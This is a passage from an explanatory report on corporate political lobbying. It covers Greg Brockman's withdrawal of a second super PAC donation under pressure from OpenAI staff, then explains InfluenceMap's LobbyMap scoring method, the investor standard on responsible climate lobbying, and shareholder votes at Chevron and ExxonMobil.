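But the statement left out Lehane's part in setting up the network. OpenAI says he was consulted at the start and has no current involvement. Transformer also published text messages in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that OpenAI has ever given money. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, but that would still show how little the distinction between the two meant to someone inside the network.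 Build American AI is a dark-money group, so election filings can't settle whether OpenAI funded it.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it".

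Some employees wanted more than that. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, launched on 18 June with money from technology workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000 by mid-July. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave to the other side. It was still an unusual step to take against a founder of their own company, especially after he had told them he was not planning to give more.

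The staff donors relied on the same freedom to donate as Brockman, so they could not consistently argue that an employee's politics must match the company's. They had a better argument based on his rank as president.

### What the withdrawal left in place

Brockman never announced his decision publicly. The New York Times revealed it on 30 September, more than three months after the Slack message, and representatives of the Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment.

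The super PAC kept the first $25 million. According to The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, that was about a third of what the group had raised when OpenAI published its statement. Even without the second payment, the network finished the election with money left over. QuitGPT had demanded a commitment to stop all such donations, but Brockman only told staff privately that he had no current plans to give more to Leading the Future. He made no commitment about future elections, and no public evidence shows that he asked the group to change its advertising or return the money.

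OpenAI itself has since backed another outside group. Yildirim, citing Axios, reports that it is among the supporters of the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will work with local politicians on standards for data centers and try to prevent moratoriums on building them. The June statement did not rule out either activity, but it did say that OpenAI would make its case "in our own name".

The Times report came at an awkward time for Brockman. The day before, on 29 September, he had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House on OpenAI's behalf. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as did Elon Musk. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor assess whether the controls worked and have a board committee review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed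 accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Three weeks later, Rozen's Reuters article *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026) contrasted that signature with the spending Brockman had helped to fund. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions across at least 48 congressional races. Rozen found that two candidates it supported, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. A third, Andy Barr in Kentucky, wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Charlie Blaettler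 of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of offering "lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC to defeat regulation's supporters.

The contradiction is weaker than the headline suggests. The accord's steps are voluntary, and it says only that it "may make sense" to turn them into law over time. Trump, who promised the same day not to stifle AI's growth, praised the companies for "self-policing". A person can therefore sign the accord and consistently oppose binding regulation. Leading the Future's choice of candidates conflicts much more clearly with Lehane's call, three weeks before the accord, for mandatory federal rules.

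In his defence, Brockman wrote on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future likewise told Rozen that it wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". By the summer, after its campaign against Bores, it had endorsed New York's RAISE Act. But the Act was already law by then, and the spending was meant to keep Bores, who helped write it, out of Congress.

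The accord also weakens Brockman's defence that his largest gifts on AI policy were personal. He signed the accord, a statement on AI safety, for OpenAI, so a legislator who meets him cannot easily tell whether he is speaking for the company or for himself.

### What probably changed Brockman's mind

The strongest evidence points to staff, rather than customers, as the reason for Brockman's decision. In his message to staff explaining it, he mentioned the distraction for "people here" but not lost customers. He sent the message shortly after the meeting with Lehane. Staff have real power over the company because, as Obsolete argues, AI researchers are scarce and rivals would gladly hire them. Lovely's headline claim that employees "forced" Brockman to back down may be a little strong, since he had promised them only that he had no plans to give more.

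However, the payment was already late before that meeting. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March. Brockman may already have had doubts, or he may simply have been slow to pay. In a May interview he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, but by then he was under pressure to say so.

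The boycott started early enough to have contributed to the delay. But it grew fastest after the Pentagon deal, so OpenAI could not have inferred from even a large loss of subscribers how many of them cared about super PACs. Brockman first responded to the criticism by defending his donations, telling WIRED in February that they served OpenAI's mission. No evidence has emerged that he regrets the gift to MAGA Inc., which first angered the boycotters. QuitGPT probably helped make the donations widely known, but its direct effect on the decision seems small.

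The effect of bad publicity is harder to separate from that of the staff's anger, because employees read the same news. In May, WIRED reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Days after OpenAI condemned fake grassroots campaigns in a June statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts, including one that had posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent imagery. These stories would have embarrassed Brockman even if nobody at OpenAI had complained. In September, Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the super PAC's help. That was too late to influence the decision Brockman had announced in June, but it may have made it harder for him to change his mind again.

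The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside the company. It has an interest in saying so, but its explanation is also the most reasonable one given the evidence. Pressure from staff probably mattered more than pressure from outside.

### Why outsiders could check the result

Unlike most demands about corporate lobbying, this one was easy to verify. It named a person, and the super PAC had given an amount and a date for the payment. Anyone could check the super PAC's filings to see whether the Brockmans had paid, so journalists did not need OpenAI's cooperation to establish that the money had not arrived in the first half of the year.

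In July, the filings showed that a payment was missing but not whether it was late or cancelled. A leaked message answered that. The filings also would not show a gift to Build American AI. OpenAI says the Brockmans have never made one, but outsiders cannot verify this.

The wording of a demand affects how easily people can tell whether it has been met. QuitGPT's organisers describe their core goal as getting OpenAI to "stop enabling authoritarianism", but the company and its critics could disagree about whether it had done so. "Do not pay Leading the Future the second $25 million" is easier to check. Leading the Future's year-end filing, due by 31 January 2027, will show whether the Brockmans gave it anything in the last weeks of 2026.

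## How LobbyMap scores companies on climate lobbying

Checking how a company has lobbied for years, in several countries and on dozens of laws, is much harder than checking whether its president made one payment to a super PAC. InfluenceMap, a London think tank founded in 2015, does this for climate policy through LobbyMap, a public database that grades the lobbying of more than 1,000 companies and 330 trade associations from A+ to F. Its analysts work from public documents, so they don't need the companies' cooperation. Others have copied the idea. Stonestreet's *Corporate lobbying influence on human rights legislation* describes Social LobbyMap, which tracks lobbying on human rights laws and also scores companies on their trade associations.

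### The grid and the five-point scale

For each company, analysts fill in a grid of 13 questions by seven kinds of source. Four questions cover the company's general views, such as whether it accepts climate science and the need for regulation. Seven cover types of policy: carbon taxes, emissions trading, energy efficiency, renewable energy, the wider energy transition, emissions standards, and carbon sinks such as forests. The other two cover how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its trade associations.

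The sources are the company's website, its social media, its answers to CDP (a nonprofit that collects climate data from companies), its submissions to governments, news reports, statements by its chief executive or chair, and its filings and calls with investors. One cell of the grid might hold everything the company has told governments about carbon taxes. InfluenceMap gets some of the government submissions through freedom of information requests. It is considering adding lobbying registers as a source, though these rarely show which side a company took.

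Analysts score each piece of evidence from −2 to +2 and publish the quotation, the source document and a comment explaining the score. Most of the examples below come from InfluenceMap's *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2020).

| Score | Position on a government's proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Strongly supports it, or wants it stricter | Unilever called for a binding 40% energy efficiency target in Europe by 2030 |
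| +1 | Supports it in general terms | A company states its support for renewable energy legislation |
| 0 | Unclear or mixed | Germany's industry federation called a national carbon price "conceivable and doable" if it did not harm competitiveness |
| −1 | Does not support it, or supports it with conditions that would weaken it | Ford backed fuel economy standards that rose every year, but wanted them loosened |
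| −2 | Opposes it | The energy company RWE called Germany's plan to end coal power by 2038 "clearly too early" |

The −1 score is the most useful for assessing companies that say they welcome regulation. Ford did support the standards, and a researcher who read only the first half of its statement would have given it a positive score.

### A company's own score

Analysts also rate the importance of each piece of evidence from 0 to 10, so a detailed submission to a regulator counts for more than a passing remark. According to InfluenceMap (2023), evidence from the last year or two carries most of the weight, evidence older than three years carries little, and evidence older than five years carries none. A company that changes its lobbying can therefore improve its grade fairly quickly, although the old evidence stays in the archive.

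InfluenceMap then weights the cells. Submissions to governments and statements by top managers count most among the sources, and specific policies count more than general views. The weights also vary by sector. For example, emissions standards count more for carmakers. If a cell is empty, InfluenceMap splits its weight equally among the other cells for the same question.

The Organisation Score is the weighted average of the cells, converted to a scale from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). In the example below, the company and the weights are invented, and only four cells have evidence.

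| Evidence | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission to government on emissions trading | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |
| Chief executive's speech on renewable energy | +1 | 30% | +0.3 |
| Website statement on the need for climate regulation | +2 | 20% | +0.4 |
| Social media post on the UN climate talks | +2 | 10% | +0.2 |

The weighted average is +0.5. If −2 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 100, the Organisation Score is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 4 × 100, or 62.5. Without the weights, the average would be +1 and the score would be 75. InfluenceMap interprets scores above 75 as broad support for climate policy, scores from 50 to 75 as mixed and scores below 50 as increasingly obstructive. The weights therefore make it harder for a company to earn a good score with friendly statements that require nothing of it.

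In an early description of its method, InfluenceMap used a simpler calculation, dividing a company's points by the most it could have earned. Its example company earned 71 of a possible 186 points across 93 cells, for a score of 38%. The current scale cannot use this calculation, because a company that was neutral on everything would score 0, which now means full opposition. With equal weights, the same 71 points would give a score of about 69 on the current scale.

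InfluenceMap separately calculates Engagement Intensity, which measures how actively a company lobbies, whichever side it takes. A figure above 12 means the company is active, and a figure above 25 means climate policy is a strategic priority for its lobbyists. If the figure is below 5, InfluenceMap considers the evidence too thin to give an Organisation Score. Engagement Intensity helps distinguish a company that rarely lobbies from one that lobbies hard both for and against climate policy, since both could have an Organisation Score near 50.

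### Attributing a trade association's lobbying to its members

InfluenceMap counts an association's lobbying toward each member's score in proportion to how closely the two are tied. It first scores the association as it would a company. It then rates the strength of each membership from 1 to 10, based on the association's size, the company's seats on its board or committees, and the involvement of senior executives. In an association with 2,000 members, an ordinary member might rate 3 and a member of the executive committee 8. A company whose chief executive chairs a small association would rate close to 10. InfluenceMap lowers the rating if the company has clearly and publicly disagreed with the association on climate policy.

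Analysts also rate each association's political influence from 0 to 10, partly by surveying businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups. The company's Relationship Score is the average of its associations' scores, weighted by strength and influence:

Relationship Score = Σ(O × S × R) ÷ Σ(S × R)

O is the association's own score, S is the strength of the membership, and R is the association's influence. The ratings below come from an example that InfluenceMap published.

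| Association | O | S | R | S × R | O × S × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | | 213 | 103.3 |

The O column holds percentages, so 103.3 ÷ 213 gives a Relationship Score of 48%. If the company publicly disagreed with association 2, the most hostile of the six, and its strength rating fell from 3 to 1, the score would rise to 52%. If the company left that association, the score would rise to 55%. The formula therefore rewards a company for publicly disagreeing with a hostile association, and rewards it slightly more for leaving.

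This is fairer than blaming a member for every letter its association sends, or for none of them. But a company can offset a hostile association by joining a friendly one. Without association 4, the company in the example would score only 37%, although its ties to the other five would be the same. The score also leaves out private discussions, so a company that argued against an association's position in private gets the same rating as one that demanded it, unless the first company makes its disagreement public. That seems reasonable, because legislators also hear only the association's position.

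### The final grade

InfluenceMap combines the two scores as follows:

Overall Rating = (Organisation Score × (1 − W)) + (Relationship Score × W)

W is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many associations the company belongs to, how strong those ties are and how influential the associations are. This weighting keeps one or two memberships from dominating the result. The rating falls into one of 16 bands, mostly five points wide, from A+ (95 to 100) to E− (25 to 30), with F for anything lower. An association's grade depends only on its Organisation Score.

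Suppose the invented company, with its Organisation Score of 62.5, had the Relationship Score of 48 from the published example. Its rating would be 58, a C−, if W were 0.3. It would get a C if W were 0.1 and a D+ if W were 0.6. InfluenceMap has not published the algorithm that sets W, so outsiders can inspect the evidence behind a grade but cannot recalculate it. The two separate scores are more informative than the letter, because a company can get a middling grade when it supports climate laws in its own name but its associations oppose them.

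### Who decides what good climate policy is

InfluenceMap judges whether a position supports climate policy by comparing it with an outside benchmark. It compares positions on general questions, such as the future of coal, with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews published research and has 195 member governments. It compares positions on specific laws with the proposals of public bodies charged with carrying out the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to keep warming well below 2°C and as close as possible to 1.5°C.

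InfluenceMap tries to score companies against a government's original proposal, because companies may already have weakened later versions. In 2012, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency set emissions standards for cars up to 2025. In 2017, under a new administration, the agency reopened the standards and then moved to weaken them. InfluenceMap kept scoring carmakers against the original standards, which California's regulator still considered appropriate. A carmaker that agreed with the federal government's new position would therefore have scored badly.

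The IPCC benchmarks can be just as demanding. Under a 2020 benchmark, any support for new coal plants scores negatively, even if the company promises to capture their emissions. However, InfluenceMap applies separate benchmarks to countries outside the top 100 by GDP per person, which have fewer resources to change quickly.

InfluenceMap calls this approach "policy neutral" because it compares companies with what scientists and governments have said is needed and takes no position of its own. The label is partly right, since its analysts can't reward companies for sharing their own favourite policies, and a company can look up the standard it has to meet. But choosing which authority to follow is also a judgement. The IPCC describes its own work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and InfluenceMap turns that work into a scale with a right end and a wrong end. It also prefers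 the findings that involve the deepest emissions cuts and discards government proposals that clearly conflict with them. *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, a guide from the consultancy Future 500, points out that companies may genuinely disagree with the IPCC's conclusions on policy. A low grade therefore shows disagreement with the benchmark and isn't evidence of bad faith.

LobbyMap does not directly measure whether a company's lobbying matches its public statements. A company that openly opposed every climate law would get an F, however consistent it was. Readers can still find inconsistencies in the grid by comparing what a company posts on social media with what it tells governments about the same policy. Those comparisons are closer than the grades to what AI campaigners want.

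### European companies and their associations, 2019 to 2025

In May 2025, InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU’s Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) compared the lobbying of nearly 200 European companies with their lobbying in 2019, when the EU presented its Green Deal. The share whose lobbying was at least partly in line with the Paris goals rose from 24% to 52%. The share fully in line rose from 3% to 23%, while the share lobbying against those goals fell from 34% to 13%. InfluenceMap's press release, *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025), gives the 2019 share at least partly in line as 27% instead of 24%.

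Trade associations improved more slowly. Among 80 that lobby on EU climate policy, the aligned share rose from 2% to 12%. Some of the largest still scored well below 50, InfluenceMap's threshold for obstructive lobbying.

| Association | Grade in 2019 | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Leaders Group (companies that favour climate policy) | B− | A− |
| Eurelectric (electricity) | C | B− |
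| European Round Table for Industry | D+ | C+ |
| European Automobile Manufacturers' Association | E+ | D+ |
| BusinessEurope (employers' federations) | E+ | D− |
| Confindustria (Italian industry) | D | D− |

The associations' 12% is best compared with the 23% of companies that were fully aligned, because the 12% seems to cover only full alignment. InfluenceMap lists grades for 25 of the 80 associations, and 18 of those got at least a D+, which it normally counts as partial alignment. Those 18 alone would be more than a fifth of the 80. e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds* instead compares the 12% with the companies' 52%, which makes the gap between companies and associations look larger than it is.

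InfluenceMap suggests that associations drift toward the positions of the few members who object most strongly, often companies that depend on fossil fuels. The e-mc2.gr article suggests that companies may also pass their less presentable requests to their associations. Edward Collins of InfluenceMap had said years earlier, in Truthout's *Industrial Firms Are Using Trade Associations to Oppose Climate Policy*, that companies were increasingly outsourcing "the worst lobbying activities". A company can fairly ask for some sympathy if a noisy minority outvoted it, but not if it outsourced its opposition. LobbyMap's data can't distinguish the two explanations, because doing so would require the associations' internal records.

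### Lobbying that leaves no public trace

InfluenceMap acknowledges that its method misses private meetings and hidden payments. Its definition of policy engagement includes campaign funding, but none of its seven sources is an election filing, so the score could omit a super PAC entirely.

The gaps probably make companies look better than they are, because a company has good reason to publicise its support for a law and keep its objections quiet. Morio and Manning, in *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2023), turned more than 10,000 LobbyMap documents into a dataset for training language models. They found that the companies' positions leaned positive, and suggested that companies often want to improve their reputations.

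The rule for empty cells can make this worse. If nobody had found the invented company's submission on emissions trading, and InfluenceMap had spread that cell's weight equally over the other three, the company's score would have risen from 62.5 to 89. OpenAI benefited from a similar gap until TIME published OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act.

Counting missing evidence as opposition would be unfair to companies that a policy doesn't affect. InfluenceMap has better remedies: it gives heavy weight to government submissions and files freedom of information requests. But these work only where officials keep documents and release them. Companies' own reports are usually incomplete too. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* found that nearly three-quarters of the world's largest companies report something about their direct lobbying, but only 15% do so completely and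 accurately. Nearly 90% disclose little or nothing useful about their industry associations, which is one reason investors have written a standard for such reports.

### Judgement and disputes

InfluenceMap says its system should produce identical results whoever does the scoring. That is hard to achieve because scoring involves interpreting lobbyists' prose. An analyst has to decide whether a condition is a "major" one that would weaken a policy, which earns −1, or a modest one, which earns 0. The published comments let readers challenge a particular decision, but they don't show how often two analysts would agree. InfluenceMap could measure this by having analysts score the same documents independently and publishing the results, but its methodology reports no such test.

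Attempts to automate the scoring offer only indirect evidence. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research on language models, reports that models matched LobbyMap's labels poorly, scoring between 31% and 57.3% depending on how strictly researchers marked them. But those models were much weaker than today's, and they had to find the right pages and identify the policy as well as judge the company's position, so their failures are little evidence of whether trained people would agree. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) describes a newer system, tested on InfluenceMap's data, that finds relevant passages and drafts a score with a reason. Such tools could help InfluenceMap cover more companies, but if they learn from its past decisions, they will also copy any bias in them.

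Companies can comment on their profiles at any time, and InfluenceMap says it has more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations. Some disputes are about values, so corrections can't settle them. InfluenceMap gave Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, a −2 for arguing that emissions trading would harm economic activity and competitiveness. In October 2020 Keidanren denied that it was sabotaging climate policy. One of its directors, Masami Hasegawa, said that decarbonisation was not the only important goal, according to a Financial Times summary on InfluenceMap's home page. Hasegawa is right that governments have other goals, but LobbyMap doesn't weigh them. Groups with good grades are happier to accept the method. For example, CISL, the Cambridge institute that convenes the Corporate Leaders Groups, announced the groups' score of 92 itself.

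### Whether the scores change behaviour

LobbyMap did not necessarily cause the improvement in Europe. The EU adopted most of the Green Deal's laws between 2019 and 2024, and many companies invested in cleaner technology over the same years. InfluenceMap itself attributes the change mainly to these long-term investments, which give companies a reason to want stable climate laws. Researchers could better test LobbyMap's effect by comparing scored companies with similar ones that InfluenceMap had not yet scored. They could do this as the database expands by reviewing the newly added companies' older documents.

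Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this kind of pressure. In 2019 Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, wrote an open letter asking its trade associations to confirm that their climate positions matched Unilever's. LobbyMap is designed to encourage such letters, although Unilever already had a strong record and might have sent it anyway. Companies may also improve their language more than their lobbying. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* found that a third of the companies and associations it analysed publicly supported science-aligned climate action, which it said positioned them as climate-conscious "at least rhetorically".

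Better scores also do not guarantee better laws. While European companies' grades were rising, associations including BusinessEurope pressed for a 12-month delay to the EU's deforestation rules and got it. In early 2025 the European Commission proposed scaling back its carbon border tax, as BusinessEurope and the French and Italian federations had asked. InfluenceMap does not claim to measure how much any company or association affected a decision, and the Commission may have had its own reasons. But a count of supportive companies gives large and small ones equal weight and does not show which of them officials listened to. InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* warned in 2025 that the progress was "under threat" from polarisation and aggressive lobbying by the fossil fuel industry.

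## The climate lobbying disclosure standard and shareholder votes

InfluenceMap judges companies' lobbying from the outside. Some shareholders also want companies to examine their own lobbying and publish what they find, because a company has information no outside analyst can see, such as what it argued inside a trade association. In March 2022 the Church of England Pensions Board, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and BNP Paribas Asset Management launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which lists 14 things they expect of companies. Companies that ignored it risked a shareholder vote, Jessop (2022) reported for Reuters.

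According to the Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying*, the investor networks behind the launch had more than 3,800 members with over $130 trillion. That figure measures the size of the networks, not the holdings of investors who had promised to vote against companies that fell short.

### The 14 indicators

The table follows the wording of *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022), a guide for the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US shareholder group.

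| Area | Indicators | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitment | 1–3 | Commit publicly to lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement, both directly and through others, in every country and part of the business |
| Oversight | 4–5 | Make the board responsible for overseeing climate lobbying and a senior manager responsible for running it |
| Review | 6–7 | Check all its climate lobbying every year and set up a process for consulting stakeholders |
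| Disagreement with associations | 8 | Act when a trade association's climate lobbying conflicts with the Paris goals |
| Supportive lobbying | 11 | Lobby for policies that would help to meet the goals |
| Publication | 9–10, 12–14 | Publish a detailed yearly review, its memberships, fees and roles in associations, what it did about conflicts, and what its lobbying achieved |

The investors define lobbying broadly enough to include advertising and social media. They also specify that a company can act on a disagreement with the association by challenging it publicly, withdrawing its funding, or suspending or ending its membership, according to Trellis' *This is what 'responsible' climate lobbying looks like*.

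Hodgson and Rembert looked at more than 70 companies and found none that fully met indicator 2, which requires a company to apply its commitment to all its subsidiaries, partnerships and countries. Companies could mostly fix this by writing a clearer policy. Disagreements with trade associations are harder to resolve, because companies often stay in a group that helps them on tax or trade even though it opposes their climate goals. According to the guide, such trade-offs exist but companies should explain them, and the stock sentence "we don't always agree with our trade associations on every issue" is not an adequate explanation.

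The hardest judgement is whether an association that opposes a climate bill is obstructing climate policy or objects only to that bill. The same question arose with AI companies and SB 1047. Hodgson and Rembert answer it by looking at an association's record over several years. The US Chamber of Commerce had made supportive statements about the Paris Agreement, but investors found that it had consistently opposed major climate policies for five years, which is hard to explain as a series of objections to particular policies.

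ExxonMobil's *2022 Climate Lobbying Report* uses a more lenient test. The company doesn't necessarily count an association's opposition to a climate bill as misalignment if the association accepts the need for action and objects only to part of the bill or prefers a cheaper approach. That is fair for a single bill, but an association could oppose every bill for these reasons and still count as aligned.

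In *Company lobbying and climate change*, Sullivan, Black and colleagues (2022) suggested that governments consider making companies' climate lobbying more transparent. They also wanted companies to explain any discrepancy between their lobbying and their public positions. That request would be easy to apply to AI companies because it needs no outside benchmark like the Paris Agreement.

### How InfluenceMap grades a company's own review

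InfluenceMap checks these reviews for Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign that targets about 165 of the world's largest emitters. It scores each review separately from the company's actual lobbying, which it grades from A+ to F.

Analysts award 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven criteria. Three are about procedure: whether the company commits to an annual review, whether it explains how it decides that lobbying is aligned, and whether it says how and when it will escalate a disagreement with an association. The other four are about results. The company should identify every conflict between its own lobbying and the 1.5°C goal and report what it did about each one, then do the same for its associations. InfluenceMap converts the total, out of 14, into a percentage. A company broadly meets the criteria if it scores at least 75%, and partly meets them if it scores at least 25% but less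 than 75%.

A company with perfect procedures that admitted no real conflicts would get 6 points out of 14, or 43%, which still counts as a partial pass. To reach 75%, it would need 11 points, at least five of them for results. This design is sensible because a company can write a procedure without changing anything else.

Analysts compare a company's review with InfluenceMap's own database to decide whether the company has found all its conflicts. A company that honestly disagrees with InfluenceMap about an association loses points, so the review score measures agreement with InfluenceMap as well as candour.

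A company passes a separate accuracy test if its account of its own lobbying omits no more than one significant item in the database and its account of its associations is about as complete. A general statement of support for the Paris Agreement does not count. In 2024, just 1% of the campaign's target companies published a detailed and accurate account, according to InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025). InfluenceMap's better-known figure of 15% comes from a larger group of companies and covers only their direct lobbying.

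The UN-supported investor network PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment) pointed out in 2018 that a company can be highly transparent, and in full agreement with its associations, while they all lobby against climate policy. For example, a company that described its campaign against a carbon tax in complete detail would pass the accuracy test but still get a poor grade for the campaign.

In practice, few companies are so frank. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* (2025) reports that companies whose direct and indirect lobbying conflicts with the 1.5°C goal fail "across the board" to identify those conflicts. Most of the improvement in reporting has come from companies that were already lobbying for climate policy. Unilever and Enel, the first two to reach InfluenceMap's best-practice standard, had fewer conflicts to disclose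 than an oil company would.

Good scores for general climate disclosure are an even weaker guide to a company's lobbying. Of the 25 companies that InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Footprint* (2022) ranked as the most negative and influential on climate policy, 10 had CDP climate disclosure scores of A− or better. Governance scores have the same weakness. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) found evidence of board-level oversight at 91% of the target companies, but only 2% met InfluenceMap's criteria for their actual lobbying.

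### The votes at Chevron and ExxonMobil

Investors usually start with private talks and file a shareholder resolution if these fail. In 2019, 200 institutions managing $6.5 trillion wrote to Chevron and ExxonMobil about their climate lobbying. ExxonMobil didn't answer, and the investors considered Chevron's reply unresponsive. BNP Paribas Asset Management then filed resolutions at both companies.

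The results below come from Climate Action 100+ (2020) and, for 2021, from PRI's *Report on corporate climate lobbying in line with Paris Agreement* and *Report on lobbying at ExxonMobil Corporation*.

| Company | Year | Votes for the lobbying resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron | 2020 | 53% |
| Delta | 2020 | 45.9% |
| Duke Energy | 2020 | 42.4% |
| ExxonMobil | 2020 | 37.5% |
| Caterpillar | 2020 | 34% |
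| General Motors | 2020 | 33% |
| United Airlines | 2020 | 31.4% |
| ExxonMobil, on alignment with the Paris Agreement | 2021 | 63.8% |
| ExxonMobil, on lobbying policy and payments | 2021 | 55.6% |

*As climate risks skyrocket* (2021), by Ceres, a nonprofit that helps coordinate the campaign, found that average support for climate lobbying resolutions rose from 33% in 2020 to 47% in 2021, when six of the 13 that reached a vote won majorities. A few very large asset managers accounted for much of the rise in support for climate proposals in general. BlackRock, which had supported the Chevron resolution, voted for 41% of all climate proposals it considered in 2021, up from 10% the year before. Vanguard's support rose from 14% to 37%.

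After that, most companies preferred to negotiate. Hodgson and Rembert report that investors filed more than 20 resolutions on Paris-aligned lobbying in the United States and Canada for 2022 meetings, and withdrew 80% of them because the companies had promised progress. Such promises are worth less than published reports, but counting only the votes would still miss most of what the resolutions achieved.

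The wording of these resolutions limited what even a majority vote could achieve. At ExxonMobil, investors asked the board to report within a year on "if, and how" the company's lobbying aligned with keeping warming well below 2°C, the risks of any lobbying that didn't, and its plans to reduce those risks. They didn't ask ExxonMobil to stop lobbying against anything. Climate Action 100+ described the Chevron resolution as seeking a commitment from the company to align its lobbying, but the version in ICCR's *Climate Lobbying Report* only urged the board to assess the lobbying and report on it.

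Chevron published a report finding that its own positions were in line with the Paris Agreement and that its trade associations' positions were in line with its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chevron Fails Shareholders* called this "worse than a box-ticking exercise". The group campaigns against the oil industry, but its main objection is sound: agreement between a company and its associations proves little if the company's own position is weak or vague. The same would be true if an AI developer promised only to support "balanced regulation" and then found that TechNet agreed.

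A month after the 2021 vote at ExxonMobil, Greenpeace UK's journalists published videos in which two of the company's lobbyists appeared to contradict its public positions on climate policy. The chief executive, Darren Woods, distanced the company from their remarks. BNP Paribas cited the videos when it refiled its resolution for 2022 (the text is in ICCR's *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying*), but later withdrew it.

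ExxonMobil has since published yearly reviews. For 2022 it assessed the 56 associations it considered active on climate policy, less than 5% of its memberships, and rated 52 of them aligned. Its standard was "helping society achieve its ambition for a net-zero future", which is much looser than InfluenceMap's. But the company also lists more than 100 US groups it supports, with the lobbying expenses they reported to it and the issues they lobbied on. Federal lobbying reports don't link associations to their funders in this way.

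### Leaving a trade association

ExxonMobil rated one association, the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA), as misaligned in 2021 and left it in 2022. It said that IPAA had no climate policy principles and had opposed strong methane rules. Hiar (2024), in *Exxon leaves oil lobbying group over climate differences*, reported that the company announced its departure in a review it had quietly posted that week. ExxonMobil still had some ties to IPAA because it backed 11 state or regional groups that coordinate their federal lobbying with the association.

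Other companies had left such groups earlier.

| Company | Association | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and PG&E | US Chamber of Commerce | 2009 |
| Shell | American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) | 2019 |
| BP | AFPM | 2020 |
| Equinor | IPAA | 2020 |
| Total | American Petroleum Institute | 2021 |

Apple and PG&E left more than a decade before the Standard existed, so companies can act without one. An exit doesn't always show that a company has become stricter. ExxonMobil was also "no longer active" in two groups that it had rated as aligned, including the World Business Council for Sustainable Development.

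Some companies stay in a trade association and try to change it. ExxonMobil credits its own efforts, in part, for moving the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber closer to its views on climate. It also upgraded the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) from misaligned to partially aligned. Peterson (2024) reports in *Public Pressure on ExxonMobil Works. Little Else Does* that AFPM earned the upgrade by posting a statement claiming support for the Paris goals, while still opposing renewable fuel standards and denying that the US Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases. Peterson works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and is not neutral, but a reformed association should lobby differently on at least one specific law.

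A company may reasonably fear that speaking out alone will reduce its influence in an association. PRI suggested that such a company approach other members about a joint public statement. If OpenAI and Anthropic were still members of TechNet when it objected to SB 53's lighter treatment of small developers, they could have tried this.

### Whether the pressure changed lobbying

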